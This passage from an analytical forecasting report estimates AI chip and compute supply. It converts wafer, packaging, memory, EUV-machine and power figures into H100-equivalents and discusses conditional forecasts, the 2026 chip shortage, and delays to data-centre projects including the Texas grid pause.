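Because experts' time was short, colleagues who knew their views stood in for them during the filtering. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings ran opposite to those the experts later gave. A question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the experts. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this could be noise. Still, it may be the most useful finding for someone choosing compute factors, because it gives forecasters a reason to do their own screening and to put a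 rejected factor or two back in as a check.

The main practical objection is the amount of work involved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest turning only one or two events from each interview into full questions, and possibly using language models for part of the work. At a forecasting event in 2023, Molly and a collaborator had people judge intermediate questions without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the judges rated questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by humans. The test was small and informal, and the model is now very old. Drafting a long list of questions is probably the easiest part to automate, since the forecaster still has to supply the probabilities.

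### Key factors on Metaculus

Metaculus question pages have a "key factors" section where users can add things that might influence the forecast. The section was empty in October 2025 for the question on total AI compute capacity, and in September 2025 for the question on the largest owner's share.

Adding entries such as "HBM shortage" and "US export controls" to the compute question would be of limited help. Readers would learn that both might matter, but not whether one might matter ten times as much as the other. They also wouldn't know whether existing forecasts already assumed a shortage, or whether "export controls" meant tighter or looser ones. To use either entry, a forecaster needs an event with a date, its probability, and a forecast for each outcome.

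The site does use weights elsewhere, in indexes that combine several forecasts into one number, for example on how ready the world is for artificial general intelligence (Metaculus, 2025). Each forecast in an index has a direction and a weight. The people who build the index can choose the weights, because these are part of what they mean by "ready", whereas a forecaster has to estimate how much HBM matters to the compute stock.

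Metaculus introduced another feature, links between questions, as an experiment in August 2025, and then announced a contest to test them (Metaculus, 2026). Every participant who created links would get a forecasting bot that used them, and Metaculus would score each bot against a baseline bot that had no links. When a forecast on one question changed, the bot would take that change into account in its forecasts on the linked questions. The contest is a good test of whether factors improve accuracy, which the extinction study couldn't measure, though the organisers expected noisy results.

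### A conditional forecast isn't a causal effect

High capex can be a sign of scarcity. If the industry can make only 10 million H100e in a year and competition among AI companies raises the price from $25,000 to $35,000 per H100e, spending on chips rises from $250 billion to $350 billion for the same amount of compute.

The effect on conditional forecasts can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stock has a 0.3 chance of passing a threshold if chips are scarce and a 0.7 chance if they're plentiful, whatever buyers spend. Suppose also that chips are scarce in 75% of cases with high capex and 25% of cases with low capex.

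P(pass | high capex) = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4

P(pass | low capex) = 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6

High capex lowers the forecast by 20 percentage points even though, by assumption, it has no effect on the stock. In reality, high capex could easily raise the forecast instead, since suppliers also build factories in response to large budgets.

0.4 is the correct answer for a forecaster who only wants to react to the news that capex is high. It would be wrong for a government deciding whether to subsidise data centres, and it would mislead a forecaster who knew that a tax break had raised capex, because that increase wouldn't indicate scarcity.

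The same confusion arose over the extinction study. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links between events to be causal, and didn't ask the experts whether they were. On average, the experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems first deprived many people of basic rights as it would be otherwise. A reader, Will Aldred, commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that this was surprising, since such an event might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Both views can be right, because the event would be evidence that AI is dangerous and might also cause people to make it safer. The institute replied that the sample was very small. In another of its projects, a largely overlapping group had expected the risk to fall after a series of deadlier incidents.

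A pair of forecasts about computing restrictions has the same difficulty. Metaculus asked when AI systems would be capable of developing AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted compute before 2026. The forecast date was July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one. These dates are 15 months apart, but governments are more likely to restrict compute when AI is advancing quickly, and in that case a restriction would cause a delay longer than 15 months. Only 12 people took part. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one, and nobody can score it.

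One remedy is to split the question by the suspected common cause. In the example above, asking about high and low capex separately for scarce and plentiful chips would have shown that there was no effect. This multiplies the number of questions, so it's practical only for one or two important factors. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus suggests conditioning on policies that someone has credibly committed to, because they are less entangled with the outcome than later actions are.

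He also suggests asking people directly how much one thing would change another. That avoids the problem of common causes, but the answers may be impossible to score, since nobody observes both the world where buyers spent more and the otherwise identical world where they didn't.

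## Estimating chip output from fabs, packaging and memory

News about chip supply comes in wafers per month, machines and billions of dollars, while the forecast is in H100e. Converting these figures to H100e takes a few multiplications, but it is harder to determine which input limits output.

### From wafers to H100e

Epoch AI works from chips back to the materials they used. A forecaster runs the same formulas the other way:

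chips from logic = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

chips from packaging = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

chips from memory = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Yield is the share that passes testing. Packaging yield appears in all three lines because a failed package wastes all three inputs.

Take Nvidia's B300, which has two processor dies, eight stacks of HBM holding 288 gigabytes in total, and the computing speed of about 2.5 H100s. Suppose, for illustration, that each die measures 800 square millimetres, 70% of dies work, 95% of packages work, and HBM costs $15 per gigabyte. (Epoch AI's range for die yield on advanced processes is 50–85%.) A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a wafer:

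dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

Here A is the area of a die and r is the usable radius of the wafer, which is 147 millimetres after excluding Epoch AI's 3-millimetre rim. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The formula gives 62 dies, of which 43 work. These make almost 22 chips, of which 20.6 survive packaging, so a logic wafer yields about 51 H100e.

The dies and memory stacks cover about 2,600 square millimetres of the packaging base. The same formula gives 13 packages per CoWoS wafer, which yield 12.4 working chips, equivalent to 31 H100e. Allowing for failures, each working chip uses 303 gigabytes of HBM, which costs about $4,550.

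The table shows how many B300s the world could have made if each input's whole 2025 supply had gone to them.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Million B300s | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2.17 million TSMC wafers, 5-nanometre family | 45 | 112 |
| Packaging | about 640,000 CoWoS wafers | 7.9 | 20 |
| Memory | $35 billion of HBM | 7.7 | 19 |

Estimated output is the smallest of the three limits, 19 million H100e. The memory and packaging limits are too close to rank, since an HBM price of $14 would make packaging the lowest. The logic limit is nearly six times higher, and no plausible error in the assumptions would close that gap. The industry sold only about 13 million H100e in 2025, partly because some supply went to other users and older chips provide less computing power per gigabyte of memory. An H200 needs 141 gigabytes for one H100e, compared with 115 for a B300.

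Yield and chip size can change these results a lot. Raising die yield from 50% to 85% gives 70% more chips per logic wafer, though in 2025 most of the extra dies would have gone unpackaged. By the formula above, a package with 25% more area cuts the number per wafer by about 29%, rather than the 20% implied by area alone, because more of the wafer's edge is wasted.

### Who used what in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the real mix of chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon uses over 90% of CoWoS and HBM but about 12% of advanced logic. The estimate measures HBM by value and counts wafers from 3- to 5-nanometre processes as advanced logic.

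The study starts from chip sales and adds changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It multiplies the number of chips by the logic, packaging and memory each one uses, then divides by the supply available when the chips were being made. Factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, when the memory must also be on hand. The logic in 2025's chips therefore came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that supply at 3.2–3.5 million wafers, and the corresponding packaging and memory supplies at 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM.

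Few of these inputs are known exactly, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain one a low, a most likely and a high value, which define a triangular distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the median, with an interval containing the middle 90% of results. The simulation draws each input independently, which is reasonable for wafer prices and memory prices, but less so for the yields of two Nvidia chips that go through the same packaging lines. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so the interval is probably too narrow.

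Epoch AI's later and more detailed model puts the shares at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The logic share is lower than the earlier 12% partly because the later model counts wafers when TSMC finishes them, about 10 weeks before sale, which moves the comparison to a period with more supply. The companies' estimated wafer use fell only slightly, from about 406,000 (12% of 3.4 million) to about 383,000 (10% of 3.8 million).

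The quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers' share of CoWoS peaked at 99% in the first quarter, then fell to 84% by the fourth as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, because a B300 carries 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. These two peaks are among the least certain estimates. In many simulations of the first quarter, the designers used more CoWoS than existed, and the HBM peak depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigned to that quarter.

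The chip numbers also carry over any errors in Epoch AI's sales database, and the die sizes and yields come from public specifications and analysts. Companies don't say what their inventories contain, so the first study assumed that half of the unfinished chips had reached packaging, while the later one assumes 70% for Nvidia. Neither counts inventories at Google or Amazon, which probably makes their shares too low.

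Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. The gap was wider for Broadcom, which handles Google's chips: JP Morgan's 2025 figure was 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI's was 81,000. SemiWiki's shares for AMD and Google also match Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI used SemiWiki for its capacity figures, so the two sources are not fully independent.

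AI chips took 12% of logic production, and other customers used the remaining 88%. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* calls logic a "softer constraint" than HBM or packaging because AI companies could outbid customers like Apple.

### The shortage of 2026

AI chip designers quickly outbid TSMC's other customers for wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March 2026 analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers that year and 86% in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 were all using the 3-nanometre process at about the same time, while most earlier AI chips had used the 5-nanometre family. TSMC had no cleanroom space for more machines, and Chiam and colleagues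 expected its 3-nanometre lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

The jump from 12% to 60% exaggerates the change because the 12% covers AI processors on 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, while the 60% covers 3-nanometre wafers only and includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers.

Smartphones were the obvious source of more wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that switching a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI chips would yield about 1.5 million TPUv7s or 0.7 million Rubins. The TPUs would equal about 3.5 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the baseline's sales for 2026.

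The Rubin figure implies only about six chips per wafer, compared with 20.6 for the B300 above. Poor yields can't explain the gap, since even a 50% yield would give almost 15 B300s per wafer. Chiam and colleagues may also be counting the 3-nanometre CPUs and network switches in each Rubin rack, though this is a guess. If it's right, a forecast based only on AI processor dies will overstate how many chips extra wafers would add.

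Reallocation also has a limit. Raising AI's share of wafers from 60% to 86% gives it 43% more wafers without new machines, but going from 86% to 100% adds only 16%. After 2027, most of the growth has to come from new capacity or the newer 2-nanometre process.

Given these numbers, one of the candidate factors, that AI chips use more than a third of advanced wafers in 2028, now looks fairly likely. At the end of 2025, about 41% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers were 3-nanometre. At that mix, AI chips using 86% of the 3-nanometre supply would take 35% of the total, before counting any made on 5-nanometre wafers. Including 2-nanometre wafers would lower the share somewhat, but a threshold of half would still be more informative for the forecaster.

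Memory makers face a similar choice between customers, but they give up more output by switching to HBM, which takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (nearly four times for the newer HBM4). Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. At three to one, the same wafer area would yield about 9 billion gigabits of HBM, or a bit over a quarter of demand. That would supply 3.8 million B300s, about 9.5 million H100e, if the memory makers also had the equipment to stack it.

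Memory makers may not want to switch production to HBM. Ordinary memory had become so expensive that its profit margins had caught up with HBM's. The expected fall in consumer shipments was also only 10–15%, which they had probably already planned for.

The same figures put total HBM demand for 2026 at about 35 billion gigabits, enough for 14 million B300s or 36 million H100e. That is close to the baseline of 32.5 million H100e, which came from sales data without using memory figures.

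Accounts differ on how tight packaging capacity is. Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing, partly because other companies could take on some of the work. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary and transcript, reports that management had named wafers as the main bottleneck in January. These accounts may differ because, as Chiam and colleagues suggest, TSMC sizes its packaging to match its wafer supply. Both would then run short at about the same time, and assuming more of one without the other would add little to a forecast of chip output.

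### What the suppliers plan

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% for advanced processes and 10–20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It kept that budget in October and said it would spend more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

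On the October call, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and moved its second Arizona fab slightly forward to the third quarter of 2027. It expects 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. These details come from *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work.

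In memory, SK Hynix (2026) said in October that its M15X plant would reach maximum capacity by the end of the year. A larger site at Yongin would begin full-scale operation in 2027, and the company planned to increase investment significantly that year. SK Hynix expected the memory shortage to last through 2030. Micron, a smaller supplier of HBM, increased its quarterly HBM sales from just over $1 billion to nearly $2 billion during its 2025 financial year. However, Chiam and colleagues reported that it was behind SK Hynix and Samsung in reaching the speeds customers wanted for HBM4.

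ASML planned to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that two further increases of 30% would bring output to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The second increase was only a possibility when ASML first mentioned it, but by October the company thought even that level would fall short of demand and was looking for ways to go further.

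Claims about demand deserve more caution than construction plans. SK Hynix called its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), but that includes deals still under discussion. Signed contracts covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also put HBM demand at twice what it could deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which cites Reuters. Customers who expect a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. TSMC's Wei said of his customers' forecasts, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it commits money.

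Revenue is a poor measure of output during a shortage. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year while its operating margin rose from 47% to 80%, so higher prices must explain much of the increase. The same problem affects Epoch AI's method of dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed wafer price. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* gives sales of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 33% from 3-nanometre chips. If wafers still made up about 85% of sales and cost $20,000 each, TSMC shipped about 655,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, up from 400,000 three quarters earlier. TSMC had run out of cleanroom space, so higher prices probably explain some of that increase.

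### The EUV limit

TSMC can build more cleanrooms within three or four years, but it still needs EUV machines to put in them. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 machines will exist by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If they made nothing but AI chips, they could produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The result depends heavily on AI's share of their time:

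| AI share of EUV capacity | New AI compute, 2026–2031 (GW) | Including the 30 GW at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 235–260 | 265–290 |
| 40% | 310–350 | 340–380 |
| 50% | 390–430 | 420–460 |

Europe 2031 forecasts a stock of about 370 GW in 2031 and compares it with the 390–430 GW in the middle column. The forecast includes hardware that already existed, so only about 340 GW has to be new, and the break-even share is 39–44%. Replacing retired chips would raise that share a little.

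EUV machines build up a chip through individual exposures called layer passes. The energy-data company Enverus puts AI's share of these passes at 20–25% in 2025 and about 30% by 2030, according to a summary in Haubert's *The Binding Constraint* (2026). Enverus expects AI's growth to come mainly from added machines, with little reallocation of existing ones. At 30%, Europe 2031's forecast could not be met. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3-nanometre wafers, which suggests a higher share, but EUV machines also print phone chips on other processes and ordinary memory. A range of 30% to 50% seems reasonable, which includes 40% but is wide enough to make the share a better key factor for 2031 than any single factory.

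The number of machines is less of a worry. ASML's plans add up to 260 between 2026 and 2028, and holding output at 110 a year would add 330 by the end of 2031. The total would then reach 700 if only 110 machines were already in use at the end of 2025, and ASML shipped 44 that year alone. So 700 looks low, though machines that arrive in 2030 or 2031 will have little time to produce anything. ASML's next model is also faster, handling 260 wafers an hour, up from 230, and owners can upgrade existing machines.

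The baseline reaches the limit sooner if AI's share stays low. The estimates here assume that the hardware sold in 2025 needs about 1.35 kW per H100e, including data centre overheads, and that efficiency improves 40% a year. Constant sales growth of 2.5x would then use up the 30% allowance during 2029, a year before it would use up the 50% allowance. The slowing path would have used about 220 GW by the end of 2029, nearly all of the 30% allowance, with two years left.

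Enverus also forecasts AI chip production of 25 GW by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. This has to be annual production, because the stock at the start of 2026 was already larger than 25 GW. The comparable figure in Europe 2031 is therefore the yearly addition, not the total stock of 370 GW. With growth slowing to 1.25x, the stock would rise from 296 to 370 GW in the final year, an addition of 74 GW.

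A second mismatch may be that Enverus counts only the power of the chips. If so, including overheads would roughly double its figure to 50 GW, with a range of 36 to 70 GW, and shrink the gap between the two forecasts from a factor of three to about 1.5.

Even so, 25 GW looks low. According to Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold in 2025 drew almost 9 GW, so reaching 25 GW in 2030 would take growth of only about 23% a year. Assuming steady growth between Enverus's figures for 2023 and 2030 gives just 3 GW for 2025, which suggests that Enverus counts fewer chips than Epoch AI does.

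### One, three and five years ahead

For a forecast one year out, the useful news is about existing plants: yields, conversions of older tools, wafers released by phone makers, and whether new HBM passes customers' tests. CoWoS capacity can also change noticeably within a year. Epoch AI expects 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. The baseline's 81 million H100e for 2027 would take about 220,000 wafers a month if every chip were a B300, but about 110,000 if the typical chip did twice the computing on the same packaging area. A delay to Rubin could therefore affect supply more than a delay to a packaging plant.

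In a three-year forecast, factories already under construction can begin to affect supply, but one approved today would at best be starting mass production. If a new fab with a hypothetical capacity of 25,000 wafers a month opens a year late, the industry loses 300,000 wafers. At 32 to 51 H100e per wafer (the lower figure is for the TPUv7), that is 10 to 15 million H100e, or 5–8% of the baseline's sales for 2028. The share would be somewhat higher once better chips provide more H100e per wafer. A delay at one fab is therefore barely a key factor, though delays at several would be.

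Wafer supply is another reason to doubt constant 2.5x growth. Sales of 508 million H100e in 2029 would need about 10 million wafers at the B300's 51 H100e per wafer, while the world made 3.8 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Even if each wafer yielded twice as much computing, AI would need about 5 million, more than the world's entire 2025 output. The slowing path needs about 2.1 million on the same assumption. AI 2027's compute forecast assumed that wafers would not be the limit, but that is hard to defend for 2029.

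The most useful news for forecasting 2031 supply concerns ASML's output, AI's share of that output, and the construction that chipmakers approve in 2026 and 2027. A new manufacturing process announced today would add little by then, since TSMC says developing a process, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years. Its A14 process, due for volume production in 2028, is far enough along to matter. Large announcements without dates deserve less weight. In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, probably enough for four or more fabs, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

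## Estimating how much hardware the available power can run

Every chip that leaves a factory also needs electricity. One division gives the number of chips that a supply of power can run:

H100e that can run = usable power ÷ facility power per H100e

Real data centres run far fewer H100s per gigawatt than the 1.4 million or so implied by the chip's rated power of 700 watts. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 GW of electrical capacity, or roughly 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent (H100e).

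### Where the other 870 watts go

The 700 watts cover only the chip. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the building needs cooling and power supplies. A fuller formula includes them:

facility power per H100e = chip power × server and IT overhead × peak PUE ÷ H100e per chip

Epoch AI uses an overhead multiplier of 1.74 for servers like Amazon's. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the capacity of the whole facility divided by the capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For Amazon, multiplying 1.74 by 1.2 gives a combined multiplier of 2.09.

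If all of New Carlisle's chips are Trainium2s, at 0.66 H100e each, then 1,570 watts per H100e implies that each chip draws about 500 watts, or 750 watts of chip power per H100e. Overheads therefore explain nearly all of the gap, and the chip's lower efficiency adds only 7 or 8%.

The match is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power first and derives the number of chips from it. The site's $35 billion cost is more useful because it shows that the 1.1 GW covers the whole facility. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), so the site has about 0.92 GW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 1.1 GW for the whole facility. Treating the 1.1 GW as IT power and then adding cooling would count cooling twice and give almost 1,900 watts per H100e.

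SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is a better test because the company disclosed its chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 946 MW of IT power in November, against 1,037 MW for New Carlisle. Yet in June Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e over the summer, about a third more than the 820,000 it expected for New Carlisle.

| Hardware | Watts per H100e | Million H100e per GW |
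|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only | 700 | 1.43 |
| H100 in a data centre | 1,530–1,780 | 0.56–0.65 |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | 1,570 | 0.64 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,030–1,200 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for 2028 | 530–620 | 1.6–1.9 |

The second row uses an overhead of 1.82, which Epoch AI took from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server. The last two rows are rough because they divide November's power figures by June's compute figures. Hyperion's figure also depends on which chips Meta buys.

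Watts per H100e fall as chips improve. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency had improved by 40% a year among leading AI chips and by 26% a year among a broader set. (An improvement of 40% cuts the watts per H100e by 29%.) Its data on record-holding sites support the higher rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that compute per watt grows about 43% a year. Hardware sold on the slowing baseline from 2026 to 2029 would need about 220 GW if efficiency improves by 40% a year and about 300 GW if it improves by 26%.

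### What can hold up a gigawatt

The world has enough electricity generation overall. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all data centres together to use about 3% of global electricity in 2030. The hard part is delivering hundreds of megawatts to one site by a particular date.

| Limit | Lead time | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Local generation | Depends partly on gas turbines, for which orders rose 70% in 2025 | On-site gas, with batteries for sudden swings |
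| Grid connection | In Texas, over a year for the transmission plan alone | Accept cuts when the grid is busy, or stay off it |
| Transformers and other slow equipment | 18 months or more | Order before the connection is certain |
| Permits | Often years, with reviews and land purchases | Build somewhere else |
| Construction | Typically 12–18 months, up to 3.6 years for giant sites | Open in stages |

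The construction times come from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which reports research by Sightline Climate, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which reports research by Epoch AI. The permit entry is from MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. The 18-month figure is a threshold that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026), uses to define "long-lead equipment", so it is a minimum and gives little information about the typical wait. It is consistent with the newsletter estimate of two to four years for large transformers.

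ERCOT accepted applications for grid connections until July 2026. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) lists the final transmission plan as expected in autumn 2027. Utilities would then have to build any new lines.

These delays mostly run side by side, so adding them up overstates the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site needs 15 months of construction, 24 months for a transformer and 30 months for a grid connection, all starting now. It opens after 30 months. Faster construction wouldn't change that. Getting the grid connection a year early would save only six months, because the site would still have to wait for the transformer.

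On-site gas is the most common way for US data centres to bypass the grid, but a reliable supply needs spare generators. The IEA calculates that generating capacity must exceed the data centre's demand by 30–70%. It thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030. If that range measures generating capacity, it can support about 9–21 GW of demand. On the slowing baseline, hardware sold between 2026 and 2029 averages about 0.5 kW per H100e. On-site gas could therefore run 18–42 million H100e, less than a tenth of that baseline's 2029 stock. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building. Turbines are also scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster than a grid connection.

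ERCOT also lets sites join the grid if they agree to let it cut their supply when local lines are full. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process.

### Reading the IEA's projection

The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. A terawatt-hour measures energy over a period, so it has to become a rate before anyone can compare it with a site's capacity:

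average GW = TWh per year × 1,000 ÷ 8,760 hours

The two figures become 55 GW and 108 GW. These are averages, but a site needs enough capacity for its peak draw. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity.

These figures also cover every data centre, including those that store files and run websites. The IEA's growth rates imply an upper limit on the AI part. Total consumption grew 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, while consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50%, so a third of what those sites used that year was new. If consumption elsewhere didn't shrink, AI-focused sites added at most 70 TWh and therefore used at most about 210 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects the AI part to triple by 2030, which would bring it to at most about 630 TWh. That is an average of 72 GW, or 90–120 GW of capacity.

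The slowing baseline requires far more power, since adding its 220 GW to the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026 gives 250 GW by the end of 2029. Running at 60% of capacity, that hardware would use about 1,300 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects for all the world's data centres. If only 100 GW were available for AI, it could run about 160 million H100e, a third of the 470 million in the slowing baseline.

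One of the two has to be badly wrong, unless a great many chips sit idle. The IEA argues that shortages of energy equipment, chips and memory make faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment and many planned projects. It sees more room for higher-than-expected growth after 2030.

But its central projection implies that growth will slow abruptly. Tripling in five years means growing 25% a year, whereas the IEA's own satellite tracking shows the capacity of cutting-edge "AI factories" more than tripling in 18 months, which is at least doubling every year. Those sites are only part of the total, but chip sales also suggest that the power needed by AI hardware more than doubled during 2025, compared with the IEA's figure of 50% growth in consumption. Some of that difference may come from AI chips in data centres that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused.

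The IEA's projection is probably too low for AI, but it is a good reason to put more weight on the lower half of the 2029 range. It reflects the memory shortage as well as limits on power, and the IEA expects that shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Cutting the forecast once for memory and again to match the IEA would therefore count the shortage twice.

In a paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI called it plausible that AI capacity will exceed 100 GW by 2030. That estimate extrapolates demand and doesn't model power supply in detail, so its rough agreement with the IEA is weak evidence that enough power will be available.

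### Discounting announced projects

Announcements overstate how much power will be ready. Uptime Institute expects developers to cancel or scale back 51% of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024 (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction in February. At typical building speeds, a project started then would not open until 2027.

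The discount needs a chance of completion and a chance of being on time:

expected GW by a date = announced GW × chance the project is ever built × chance it is ready by then, if built

The chances should depend on how far a project has got. Take a hypothetical region with 10 GW due by the end of 2027.

| Stage | Announced GW | Ever built | On time, if built | Expected by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
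| Under construction | 4 | 90% | 70% | 2.5 GW |
| Announced only | 6 | 40% | 30% | 0.7 GW |

The region gets about 3.2 GW by the deadline and 6 GW eventually. A forecast that subtracted cancellations but ignored delays would give nearly double the correct figure for 2027.

Published percentages can't be used directly in this formula. Uptime Institute's 51% includes projects that shrink but still deliver some capacity. Sightline Climate's warning that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late may include projects that will never be built, so multiplying the two figures could count some failures twice.

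Epoch AI's site data need a much smaller discount for cancellation, since it leaves out projects that haven't started construction or seem unlikely to be finished. Delay is the bigger risk. Epoch AI expects its dates for existing capacity to be within three months of the actual dates 80% of the time at the largest sites, and within six months at other sites. It considers projected sites less certain, and delays more likely than early openings.

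The sites in its June 2026 table add up to about 21 million H100e by 31 December 2027, excluding a stray test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site. The total would fall to about 16 million if every unfinished phase slipped three months, and to about 14 million if every unfinished phase slipped six. Three projects, QTS Cedar Rapids, Goodnight and the expansion at Abilene, account for four-fifths of the capacity lost in the six-month case, so checking on them is a better use of time than refining an average delay.

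The table also lists about 6 million H100e for 1 January 2028, most of it at Hyperion and at OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates. This round date probably means "around the turn of the year", so a forecaster should spread the capacity over several months. Otherwise, moving a question's deadline from 31 December 2027 to 1 January 2028 would raise the total by more than a quarter.

Early evidence on Epoch AI's projections is encouraging but limited. The November power figures for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and the Stargate site at Abilene are about what its June projections would require. But these were the three largest sites in November, and a badly delayed site would have been less likely to be among them. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports on a less encouraging satellite study by SynMax. SynMax expected major projects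 involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others to miss their dates by more than three months, which the companies denied.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the grid. ERCOT stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on, and paused Batch Zero, the first group study of large power users. Sites already running could continue, and projects from 25 to 75 MW could still connect.

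The 474 GW queue reported in headlines, over five times Texas's record demand, should hardly affect a compute forecast. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) cites experts who think much of the queue is speculative or duplicated. In September, ERCOT excluded 302 GW of requests from Batch Zero, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The excluded requests total ten times the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, so forecasters should not subtract them from a supply forecast.

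The pause immediately delayed the 17 sites that lacked only final approval. Their combined peak demand is 6.6 GW, which they would take five years to reach, so an even build-up would add 1.3 GW in the first year. Hardware sold in 2026 needs about 0.96 kW per H100e, so 1.3 GW could run 1.4 million H100e. The baseline has about 41 million H100e running at the end of 2026. Losing the entire first year of build-up would lower that by about 3%, or less than two weeks' growth. The real loss by then is smaller, because the sites would have opened at various dates after August.

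A longer pause would block more capacity. ERCOT lists another 2 GW of projects due to switch on in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 6.9 GW in the second, which brings the total to as much as 15.4 GW. If all of these also take five years to reach full size, a pause lasting through 2027 would block about 3 GW by the end of that year. At 0.8 kW per H100e, that is about 4 million H100e, or 4% of the 106 million running in the baseline. If every site would have reached full size by then, which is very unlikely, the figure is 18%.

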